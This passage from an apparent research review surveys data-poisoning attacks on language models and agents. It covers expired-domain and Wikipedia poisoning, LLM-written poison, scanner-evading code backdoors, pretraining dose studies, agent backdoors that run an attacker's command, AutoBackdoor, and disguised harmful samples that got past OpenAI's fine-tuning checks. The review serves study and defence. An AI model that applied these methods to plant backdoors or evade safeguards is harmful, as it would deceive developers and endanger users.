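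The 6.5% is an estimate of the opportunity for poisoning, and a real attack on that scale would probably fail. Someone who edited thousands of articles in a day would run into Wikipedia's rate limits and bans, which the calculation leaves out. The researchers also chose the best timing with hindsight. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and an attacker interested in a few articles could try again each time a volunteer undid the edit.

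### What the maintainers changed

Cryptographic hashes are a well-known remedy for split-view poisoning. The makers of a dataset compute a hash of every picture, a short string that changes if the file changes, and publish it in the index. The downloading program recomputes the hash and discards any picture that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers of the ten datasets, six of the datasets gained hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular downloading program.

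Checking hashes can rule out harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. One of the datasets contained 3.3 million pictures at its release in 2018. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have left a developer with a third of the dataset. Checking LAION-400M's hashes is optional, and developers who want more data can ignore them.

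Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day and applying trusted volunteers' corrections before release. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that hosts the site, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikimedia adopted either proposal.

The one serious objection from the conference reviewers who accepted the paper was that the attack works only where ordinary integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw in security. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade, and that three more datasets had appeared without hashes after they first circulated their findings. Their survey supports the practical point, since two old face datasets included hashes but nearly all the programs people used to download them ignored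 the hashes.

It is unclear how much of this weakness remains in 2026. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still describes expired domains as a danger, but it relies on a 2023 talk by Will Pearce, one of Carlini's co-authors. Nobody seems to have published a newer count of the domains for sale, a survey of how many developers check hashes, or a test of whether Wikipedia's copying is still predictable. An index without hashes probably becomes easier to poison over time as more of its domains expire, though this does not affect developers who downloaded the pictures before the domains expired.

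### Choosing a source

The study makes it possible to say more precisely what choosing a source involves. An attacker needs to know four things about a place where data could be planted:

- its reach, or the chance that a developer will collect data from it
- the cost of planting an item there
- its persistence, or the chance that the item is still there when the developer collects it
- survival through filtering, or the chance that the item gets past the developer's cleaning

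If an attacker plants N items, the number that reach training is roughly

N × reach × persistence × survival

Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 items at $1 each. The developer's crawler visits 20% of the pages, half of the items on those pages are still there when it arrives, and 10% of those pass the filters. Ten items reach training, so the attacker has spent $100 for each one.

Because the three chances multiply, a defender needs to bring only one of them close to zero. A hash check does this for pictures that somebody swaps after the makers compile the index, however many people download the dataset. It does not catch a page that was already poisoned when the makers collected it, because the poisoned copy matches the recorded hash.

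Few places to plant data suit an attacker in every respect. The owner of a domain can keep a planted picture online for as long as they pay the fee, but one domain usually supplies only a tiny part of a dataset. Wikipedia was in nearly every text collection, but a false edit there may last only minutes. English Wikipedia's share of training text has also fallen, from more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, to 1.5% of the Pile, a later text collection.

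The table shows how much of the work a program could do, and what researchers had tested by early 2025.

| Property | What a program could work out | What researchers had tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | Which sites appear in published indexes | Carlini and colleagues logged real downloads from domains in ten datasets |
| Cost | The price of control over a given share of a dataset | They priced expired domains and bought a few |
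| Persistence | How long content usually lasts, and when the next copy is due | They estimated it from past Wikipedia edits, without making any |
| Survival through filtering | Whether a draft passes filters that developers have published | Little, because most experiments put the poison straight into the training set |

The gap in the last row was large. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) later estimated that only 0.13% of attempts to plant text through public comments would reach a training set.

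Most of the work in the first three rows is looking up records, prices and dates, which Carlini and colleagues did with ordinary programs and no language model. The researchers themselves chose which datasets to examine and which weaknesses to look for, and they did not build a system that could compare different kinds of source and choose one.

### Language models as writers of poison

In 2023, other researchers began using language models to write the poison samples. They skipped the choice of source and assumed that the attacker could add samples to a dataset for instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example requests and answers.

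One of the earliest examples is *Instructions as Backdoors* (May 2023). The attack replaces the instruction that comes with each training example but leaves the example's text unchanged. To get the new instruction, the attacker shows ChatGPT six examples with false labels and asks it to write an instruction that would make those labels seem reasonable.

A month later, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) presented AutoPoison, which uses a language model to write poisoned training answers. The attacker takes ordinary requests from a public dataset and has GPT-3.5 answer them under a private instruction, for example to mention a certain brand. The attacker then discards the instruction and keeps the original request with the slanted answer. A model trained on many such pairs learns to slant its answers without being told to. The attacker needs no access to the target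 model and no control over its training.

Shu and colleagues tried to make models advertise a brand and, in a separate test, refuse harmless requests with plausible-sounding reasons. They fine-tuned models with between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters on 52,000 examples, of which they poisoned 1% to 10%. For comparison, they also made poison by hand under the same conditions. The handmade advertising poison had a fixed phrase containing the brand name inserted at a random place in each answer. The handmade refusal poison used the same standard apology for every answer.

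The model-written poison worked better in both tests. Models trained on it mentioned the brand more often, and they refused requests that were not in their training data and gave specific reasons. The hand-made apologies had the opposite effect as the poisoning rate rose, because models trained on them learned to refuse without giving a reason.

Shu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict and is usually low for fluent text. The clean answers scored 3.90, the model-written advertising answers 4.86 and the hand-made ones 7.38. The hand-made advertising answers fit their requests slightly better than the model-written ones, since they were good answers with one phrase added.

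The hand-made poison was so crude that the comparison favours language models less than it first appears to. A person who wrote each answer carefully might have done as well as GPT-3.5. The experiment does show that a cheap model can replace that labour, since Llama-2-chat-13B, a small model that anyone can download, wrote poison about as effective as GPT-3.5's. AutoPoison did not check whether each answer followed the private instruction, or revise the samples after seeing how a trained model behaved. Agents that manage the generation of poison came later, with AutoBackdoor in 2025.

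### Steering a model on one subject

AutoPoison takes its requests at random from an existing dataset, so few of them concern any particular subject. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used a language model to write the requests as well. ChatGPT produced varied questions about a chosen subject, and another OpenAI model answered them under a private instruction to be subtly negative or positive. After training, the target model was meant to behave as if it had that instruction whenever a user raised the subject. The attacker could add a small number of samples, by publishing a dataset or working as an annotator, but could not influence training or alter what users typed.

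The target was Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Just 52 poison samples, or 0.1% of the data, raised the share of negative answers about a US politician from 0% to 40%. Ten times as many samples raised it only to 44.5%, probably because some questions ask for plain facts or a person's achievements and leave little room for criticism.

The effect varied by subject. At a poisoning rate of 1%, negative answers about a technology company rose from 6% to 72%, but those about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%. The researchers suggest that a model's attitude is harder to change on subjects its pretraining data cover at length.

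They compared their method with AutoPoison, which produced negative answers about the politician 10.5% of the time at the same 1% rate. The difference supports writing questions on the intended subject. Without a comparison with hand-made poison, it is unclear whether a person could have written the questions just as well. In a control that used the same questions with ordinary answers, negative answers stayed at 0.5%, so the extra attention to the politician was not the cause. ChatGPT judged whether each answer was negative, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement.

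The poisoned examples were fluent but still fairly easy to find, because the attacker deletes the private instruction, which leaves each answer a slightly poor fit for its question. Yan, Yadav and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training example for quality and removed those with low scores, which caught most of the poison in most tests. In four of seven tests, the model retrained on the remaining data was about as unbiased as one trained on clean data. The filter worked less well on abortion and on positive answers about the politician. Telling the poisoned model to avoid bias had almost no effect on its slanted opinions.

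### Disguised flaws in code

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeBreaker, an attack that adjusts its samples to get past a filter, which neither of the earlier methods did. It targets code completion models, which suggest the next lines of a program as someone writes it. The attack is meant to make the model suggest code with a security flaw when a trigger appears in the programmer's work.

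The attacker publishes flawed code in public repositories and hopes that a developer will use it to fine-tune a model. The attacker may know nothing about how the developer screens the code. Developers can scan both the training data and the finished model's suggestions for known patterns of insecure code.

Earlier attacks, none of which used a language model to write the poison, had trouble with these scanners. One put the flaw in the code itself, where the scanners found it. Two others hid it in comments, which are notes for human readers that the scanners usually skip, but a developer could defeat both by deleting comments before training. Even if the poison got through, the trained model would suggest the flaw as ordinary code, which a scanner could catch.

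In CodeBreaker, GPT-4 rewrites the flawed code so that it does the same thing but looks different to a scanner. A program runs each version through three scanners and scores it by how many scanners it gets past and how close it stays to the original. GPT-4 then rewrites the best versions again. Two other scanners, not used in this loop, test the final code. GPT-4 can also disguise the code further to get it past language models that developers use to review code.

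Yan, Wang and colleagues report that the five scanners, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 missed both the poison and the trained model's flawed suggestions. The two GPT models had caught the code from all three earlier attacks. This is a fairer comparison with previous methods than AutoPoison's, because the earlier attacks were serious attempts by other researchers.

However, the researchers kept only rewrites that passed all five scanners, so the poison was guaranteed to evade those five. The feedback came only from the defence, so the researchers still had to fine-tune models to find out whether the poison worked. They also assumed that the developer would collect the poisoned repositories.

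### False medical information

Those attacks all work on fine-tuning data. In an early 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested poison in pretraining data. They put false medical information into a popular dataset for training language models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a note from a US health agency.

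At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the experiment. The review describes the process as cheap and technically simple. But in a collection of one trillion tokens, 0.001% is 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. The researchers also added the text to the dataset themselves, so the low cost doesn't include getting thousands of false articles onto websites and through a developer's filters.

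The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, since false claims about a few treatments barely change an average score over many questions. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that developers and hospitals should not rely mainly on benchmark scores to judge whether a model is safe. It recommends testing models specifically for planted misinformation and checking their answers against medical databases.

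Alber and colleagues built a check of that kind with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the accepted relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. The check flags claims in a model's answer that the graph does not support. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that roughly one in five flags was a false alarm.

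Because the check examines a model's answers, it can catch errors from any cause, and a hospital could use it without access to the training data. It doesn't fix the poisoned model and can't trace a false claim to its source. It may also flag a correct claim that is too new to be in the database, and it offers no protection on subjects that no such database covers.

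## 2024 to 2026: How much poison a language model needs and whether it survives later training

Alber, Yang and colleagues measured the poison in their medical experiment as a share of the training data, as most researchers did at the time. Whether an attacker needs a fixed share or a fixed number of documents makes a large practical difference, because developers train larger models on more text. An attacker who needs a fixed share has to plant more documents for each new generation of models, while one who needs a fixed number can keep planting the same few. Poison in pretraining data also has to survive post-training, which mostly uses data that outsiders can't reach.

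### A fixed share

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied both questions in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained language models of five sizes from scratch, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of public text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then used clean data to turn every model into a chatbot, training it first on sample answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

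They tested four attacks separately. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat private text from its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over a rival or give a false comparison, such as naming the shorter of two rivers as the longer.

All the attacks except the backdoor for harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. Poisoned models answered up to 100% of test prompts with gibberish when the trigger was present, and otherwise behaved like clean models. With the harmful-request backdoor, triggered answers often became incoherent, but a safety classifier detected no consistent rise in harmful ones.

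That exception differs from Hubinger and colleagues' "sleeper agents" experiments (2024), in which safety training failed to remove planted backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning a pretrained model on a large amount of malicious data, which requires much more access than someone who posts text on the web would have. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their own models were too weak to learn to give coherent harmful answers.

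The 0.1% figure was a starting assumption rather than a measured minimum. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the dose of the gibberish attack, 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still clearly worked. They defended 0.1% as practical by citing Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the collection they used, so the attacker could have altered about 0.27% of the whole collection. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer collection, according to Graf and colleagues.

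The experiment could not separate the effect of the poison's share of the training data from the effect of its total amount, because every model trained on the same quantity of text. A rate of 0.1% meant 100 million tokens of poison at every model size.

### A fixed number

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, increased the amount of clean text with model size. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random positions in the training data and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

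The attack was again the gibberish backdoor, which failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the perplexity of the model's output rose after the trigger appeared. They counted a rise of 50 as a working backdoor, and with 250 documents the rise was above 200 by the end of training.

A poison document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. At the previously assumed rate of 0.1%, the largest model's data would have contained 260 million poison tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length, which is about 600 times as many as this attack needed.

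Zhang and colleagues' figures fit this result when converted from percentages to token counts. Their lowest dose that clearly worked was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or 1 million tokens, and their next lower dose was 100,000. Souly and colleagues' threshold falls within that range, between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000. The match is loose because the two groups wrote their poison differently and only Zhang and colleagues measured its effect after post-training.

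Twenty times more clean text didn't make the poison less effective. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. In their runs, models of different sizes learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poison documents, however much clean text came in between.

To check that gibberish was not a special case, the researchers trained a half-trained version of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

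The count also mattered more than the rate in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial interface to make the same switch to German. The backdoor passed an 80% success rate with somewhere between 50 and 90 poison samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in all. They summarised the pattern with a fitted formula:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

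where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count. Solving it for a success rate of 80% gives a β of about 32 when n is 1,000 and about 37 when n is 100,000. These numbers are lower than the actual runs needed, and the researchers warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula. But both the formula and the runs show that a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly changes the requirement.

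Other settings change the number of samples needed much more. When Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, the number needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 to 90. So the count is nearly constant only if the developer's other choices stay the same, and an outsider would not know those choices.

### What clean training removes

The main result, that 250 poisoned documents can backdoor a model, comes from models that had only been pretrained. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training.

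Their related experiments give some reason to doubt it. After Pythia had learned the switch to German almost perfectly, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed of decay depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier data, in ways they could not explain. Fine-tuning on clean data weakened it more. In an experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they put all the poison at the start, and the success rate had fallen almost to zero after 100,000 clean samples.

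The researchers also simulated safety training. They used German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero in Pythia and, after about 100 examples, to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test favours the defender because the clean examples directly oppose the planted behaviour. Developers train against harmful answers in general, but they are unlikely to have examples that oppose a behaviour they don't know about.

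### Backdoors in agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues followed a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent run an attacker's command, through all of post-training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. They trained it first on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for completing command-line tasks.

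Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One is a cue common in the intended victim's setting, so the victim's own request can set off the backdoor. The other is a rare string that the attacker must plant in something the agent reads. They ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and mainly report the share of prompts on which at least one run produced the attacker's command. They also report the rate for single runs.

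| Model size | Common cue, at least one success in 32 | Common cue, single try | Rare string, at least one success in 32 | Rare string, single try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues justify the first measure by noting that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a product with many users, but the single-try rate is a better guide to what happens on one occasion. For the rare string at 4 billion parameters, 10.5% of prompts produced a success within 32 tries. If every prompt had an independent 1.8% chance per try, the figure would be around 40%. The successes must therefore be concentrated on a small set of prompts, and repeating an unsuitable prompt gains the attacker little.

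The figures are averages over three training runs, which varied widely. For the common cue at 1.7 billion parameters, the share of prompts with at least one success ranged from 24% to 84%. These averages also come from the more effective of two ways of writing the poison; the highest average with the other was 3.2%.

Post-training did very little to remove the backdoor. With the common cue, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. It had scored only 30.2% just after pretraining, because it had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, so training it as an agent also made it more likely to act on the poison. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent. Ordinary capability tests showed no loss that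 might have alerted a developer.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether 250 documents were enough in their experiment. They trained five models with that number, covering all three sizes and using one or both triggers, and the success rate after post-training was 0.0% in every case. But their documents were much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain only about 50,000 tokens. A fairer comparison is with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. With that many, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command at least once on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, and the rate was 0.1% or less in three runs with smaller models.

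With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the results were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Neither the number of documents, which was the same for all three models, nor the poisoning rate, which fell steadily as the models got larger, explains this pattern. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of it.

The main tests at 0.1% used about 100 million tokens of poison, or roughly 500,000 documents. Planting a harmful action that lasts through an agent's training therefore seems to take far more poison than making a freshly pretrained model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues had left open whether more complex behaviour would need more data.

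### From a comment section to a preference

All these researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would reach training data from the comment sections of ordinary websites. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers take their text. They then replaced real comments in copies of the crawled pages with short planted ones and ran the pages through the public software used to build Dolma 3.

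Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The program that turns a web page into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Only 5.5% of those then passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the estimate of 0.13%:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Most pages lost at the first step have no place to comment. On pages that do, about 4% of planted comments would reach the training data.

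This is probably too high for a real campaign. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, where moderators or spam filters might have blocked the planted comments. Real comments that appear in a crawl have already passed those checks. The researchers also tested only one developer's filters. But an attacker could use those same public filters to improve the comments before posting them.

Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker who needs 250 poisoned pages would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which automated commenting could manage. But the 250 figure comes from an experiment with documents of 1,680 tokens, while their comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, and not just the number of documents, 250 comments would supply far less of it. The kind of poison also matters, because some developers have a language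 model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about brands and facts survived.

They therefore tested planted preferences. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. They chose a pair of competing carmakers, a pair of aircraft makers and a pair of vaccine makers, and the poison favoured one company in each pair. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to answers favouring that company than to the same answers with the names swapped. An unpoisoned model did so a little over half the time.

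At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this share rose by 19 to 21 percentage points in the pretrained models, whatever their size. At 0.001%, it rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. A fixed rate gives a larger model more poison, because it trains on more text, so this difference may not mean that larger models are more easily poisoned. Some of the results show a different pattern when arranged by the approximate amount of poison.

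| Poison tokens | Model size and poisoning rate | Shift before post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26,000 | 65 million, 0.001% | +3.0 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | +9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million, 0.001% | +11.1 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | +11.2 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million, 0.1% | +18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million, 0.01% | +17.6 points |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | +18.7 points |

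The second and third rows differ tenfold in rate and about elevenfold in model size, yet their shifts are close, and the same is true of the fifth and sixth. The experiment was not designed to compare amounts, but its results before post-training match Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of poison predicts the effect better than the rate does. At about 50 tokens per comment, 260,000 tokens is more than 5,000 comments in the final training data. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 4 million pages to get that many comments included.

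Together, these results make the count a better first guess than the rate at how much poison it takes to plant a behaviour, at least until post-training begins, but at least one attack that plants a hidden preference depends on the rate instead. The rate is also the natural measure of overall damage, where every corrupted token replaces a useful one. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this damage by how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text, and finds that the effect of a given rate depends on both the model's size and how far training has progressed.

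### Does a larger model make the attack easier?

After pretraining, Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean chat and safety data. At the 0.1% rate, this reduced the smallest model's shift from 18.6 points to 7.4, about 40% of its original size. The models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of their shift, which fell from 19.0 points to 2.6 in the larger one. When the poison read like ordinary text instead of a labelled conversation, the largest model kept no measurable shift.

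In one experiment post-training removed more of the poison from larger models, but in the other the largest model was the most dangerous after post-training. The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Run an attacker's command when a trigger appears | Favour one company at all times |
| Poison at the 0.1% rate | 100 million tokens at every size | From 2.6 million tokens to 52 million, growing with the model |
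| Model size | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Post-training | Three stages, including rewards for completed tasks | Sample answers only |
| Measure | Whether the agent produces the command | Which of two answers the model finds more probable |

The dose cannot explain the disagreement, because Graf and colleagues' largest model received twenty times as much poison as their smallest and still kept less of the effect. If anything, equal doses would have made the decline with model size steeper.

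The choice of measure explains only part of the difference. Hu and colleagues' percentages look high because one success in 32 tries is enough to count, but the single-try rate also rises with model size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. Graf and colleagues' measure detects small changes of opinion that a user might never notice, but it is imprecise at the low end because they used 20 test items for each pair of companies. The gap between a remaining shift of 0.9 points at 709 million parameters and 2.6 points at 1.3 billion may be due to chance.

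Model size is a possible explanation because the two ranges barely overlap. Preferences might fade in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and persist in larger ones. However, Hu and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. A small model may retain a rare association less well because of this extra training per parameter rather than its size.

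Whether poisoning survives post-training probably depends mostly on the attacker's goal and on what the post-training data contain. A backdoor relies on a cue that clean data rarely or never include, so training on clean data should do little to remove it. A preference for one company over another can show up in any ordinary comparison. Chat data contain many ordinary questions with balanced answers, and training on those answers could gradually remove the preference. A larger model might learn the balanced style more thoroughly.

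Earlier results from Zhang and colleagues are evidence against treating this as a general rule. The preferences they planted survived two stages of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They saw a clear link with model size only for the attack that leaked private text, where larger models did worse. Their results may differ from Graf and colleagues' because the two groups used different post-training data. Testing this would require planting both a backdoor and a preference in the same models and putting them through the same post-training.

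Fine-tuning experiments need less computing power, so researchers can run them on much larger models. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 public models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset had 5,000 samples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poison. One kind of poison taught the model to answer harmful requests, another to describe a US politician negatively, and the third to write insecure code if the prompt gave a certain year.

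Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour from the same data. The trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias, but for the code backdoor it could have been chance (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger versions learned less. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three kinds of poison after the final round of training, but this is weaker evidence because the family was left out on the basis of its result. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2's smallest version may have been unusually easy to poison, rather than its larger versions being unusually resistant.

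They also tried the same data on OpenAI's commercial models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the harmful requests, OpenAI's automatic checks disabled the resulting models. The researchers then disguised the harmful samples, and a dataset containing 2% of them passed the checks. Fine-tuning on it cut GPT-4o's refusal rate for harmful test requests in the same disguise from 94% to 4%. This test used a real product, but the attacker was a paying customer who uploaded the whole dataset, and the resulting model belongs to that customer.

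These results support Hu and colleagues on one point, that a larger model usually learns more from the same poison. They don't show whether the behaviour would last, because Bowen and colleagues did no further training afterwards. Poisoning rates on the web would also be far below 0.5%, the lowest rate they tested.

### Models larger than any of these

The largest model that any of these groups poisoned during pretraining had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The 520-billion-parameter model in the estimate that NIST cites would need 11 trillion tokens, about 42 times as many. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model of that size, where they would make up about 0.000004% of the data. The evidence that the number of documents needed stays constant covers a twentyfold range of normal dataset sizes, and a number that grew very slowly could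 look constant over that range.

These experiments differ from commercial training in more than size. Companies now often add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which they train the model on more high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how this stage affects poison. Post-training at a large company is also much longer than in any of these experiments. It could gradually remove a backdoor, as clean fine-tuning did for Souly and colleagues, or leave it intact, as agent training did for Hu and colleagues.

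The evidence also doesn't cover the whole path from the web to a finished model. Graf and colleagues measured how many comments pass the filters and, separately, how a chosen amount of poison affects a small model, but they did not train a model on the comments that passed. Hu and colleagues followed their backdoor through to a working agent, but they added the poisoned documents to a public dataset that had already been filtered.

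Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain at the end. None of the later studies reports such a test on a frontier model.

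## Late 2025 and 2026: AI agents that carry out the procedure

In the pretraining experiments, researchers chose the triggers, prepared the poisoned data and ran the tests themselves. In November 2025, a team from Singapore Management University, the University of Melbourne and Fudan University introduced *AutoBackdoor*, which uses a language model to do much of that work. They describe it as the first fully automated framework for planting backdoors with AI agents, and present it as a tool for testing defences.

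### What the agent does

A person gives the system a subject, a target behaviour (such as recommending a certain brand) and the type of trigger to look for. The agent then proposes a trigger, usually a phrase that would come up naturally in requests on that subject, and writes poison samples. Each sample pairs a request containing the trigger with an answer that shows the target behaviour.

The agent then criticises its own samples. It keeps a sample if the request sounds natural and the answer serves its purpose, rewrites it if the fault looks fixable, and discards it if a few rewrites don't help. Finally, it chooses settings such as the learning rate and starts a fine-tuning run on the clean and poisoned data.

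The agent follows a fixed sequence of steps with a standard instruction for each, so it has less freedom than the word "agent" suggests. The researchers also tried two other agent designs, and the three had success rates between 88.9% and 91.4%. A single model that planned and checked everything in its own chain of reasoning had the lowest rate, so more elaborate designs added little.

In 2023, AutoPoison used a language model to write poison but did not check the results. AutoBackdoor checks them and also generates the trigger. It does not choose a source, because the poison goes straight into the training file.

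### A gain in concealment

The main tests used 1,000 clean samples from a public instruction dataset and 10 to 200 poison samples. The researchers describe these as poisoning rates of 1% to 20%, although 200 samples out of 1,200 is 16.7%. They fine-tuned three public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two tasks. The tasks were to recommend a particular brand and to claim that a company was a leader in a field it has nothing to do with.

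For comparison, they ran four attacks with hand-made triggers. Two inserted a rare word into each request, one added a fixed opening phrase, and one used several triggers.

| Task and model | AutoBackdoor, 10 samples | Hand-made, 10 samples | AutoBackdoor, 200 samples | Hand-made, 200 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation, Llama 3.1 | 60.7% | 52.1–60.3% | 96.3% | 94.7–98.7% |
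| Recommendation, Mistral | 46.3% | 36.0–50.0% | 94.2% | 94.1–100% |
| Recommendation, Qwen 2.5 | 30.8% | 30.1–37.0% | 94.7% | 88.6–94.9% |
| False claim, Llama 3.1 | 25.5% | 35.3–40.9% | 98.3% | 98.2–100% |
| False claim, Mistral | 60.8% | 41.2–84.3% | 100% | 97.5–100% |
| False claim, Qwen 2.5 | 13.1% | 12.9–68.6% | 63.1% | 68.8–90.2% |

With 200 samples, AutoBackdoor was about as effective as the hand-made attacks on Llama and Mistral. Each test set had only 50 prompts, so one prompt changes a result by two percentage points. On Qwen 2.5, it was the weakest of the five attacks at planting the false claim. The researchers write that with 100 samples it beat two of the hand-made attacks on that task, but their table shows 43.7% for AutoBackdoor and 46.9% and 48.7% for the other two.

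The low-dose results on the recommendation task also need to be corrected for the baseline rate. The trigger is a product category and the target is one of the best-known brands in it, so an unpoisoned Llama 3.1 already names the brand in 33.4% of tests. Ten poison samples raised the rate from about 33% to 61%.

The agent did improve concealment. When GPT-4 checked the requests for signs of tampering, it flagged nearly all of those containing a rare word, 40% to 70% of those from the other two hand-made attacks, and only 5% to 8% of AutoBackdoor's. However, the agent had already revised its samples to sound natural, which is much the same quality GPT-4 was judging.

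The hand-made triggers were also cruder than necessary. In 2023, Yan, Yadav and colleagues used the subject of a request as the trigger and added no text, but the version of their attack in this comparison adds a conspicuous opening phrase to each request. A person could have picked an ordinary category name as a trigger without an agent's help.

GPT-4 judged each request separately, which helps this kind of attack. A defender who looked at the whole dataset might notice that 200 of 1,200 answers mention the same brand. None of the five defences the researchers tried includes such a count.

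### Removing the backdoor

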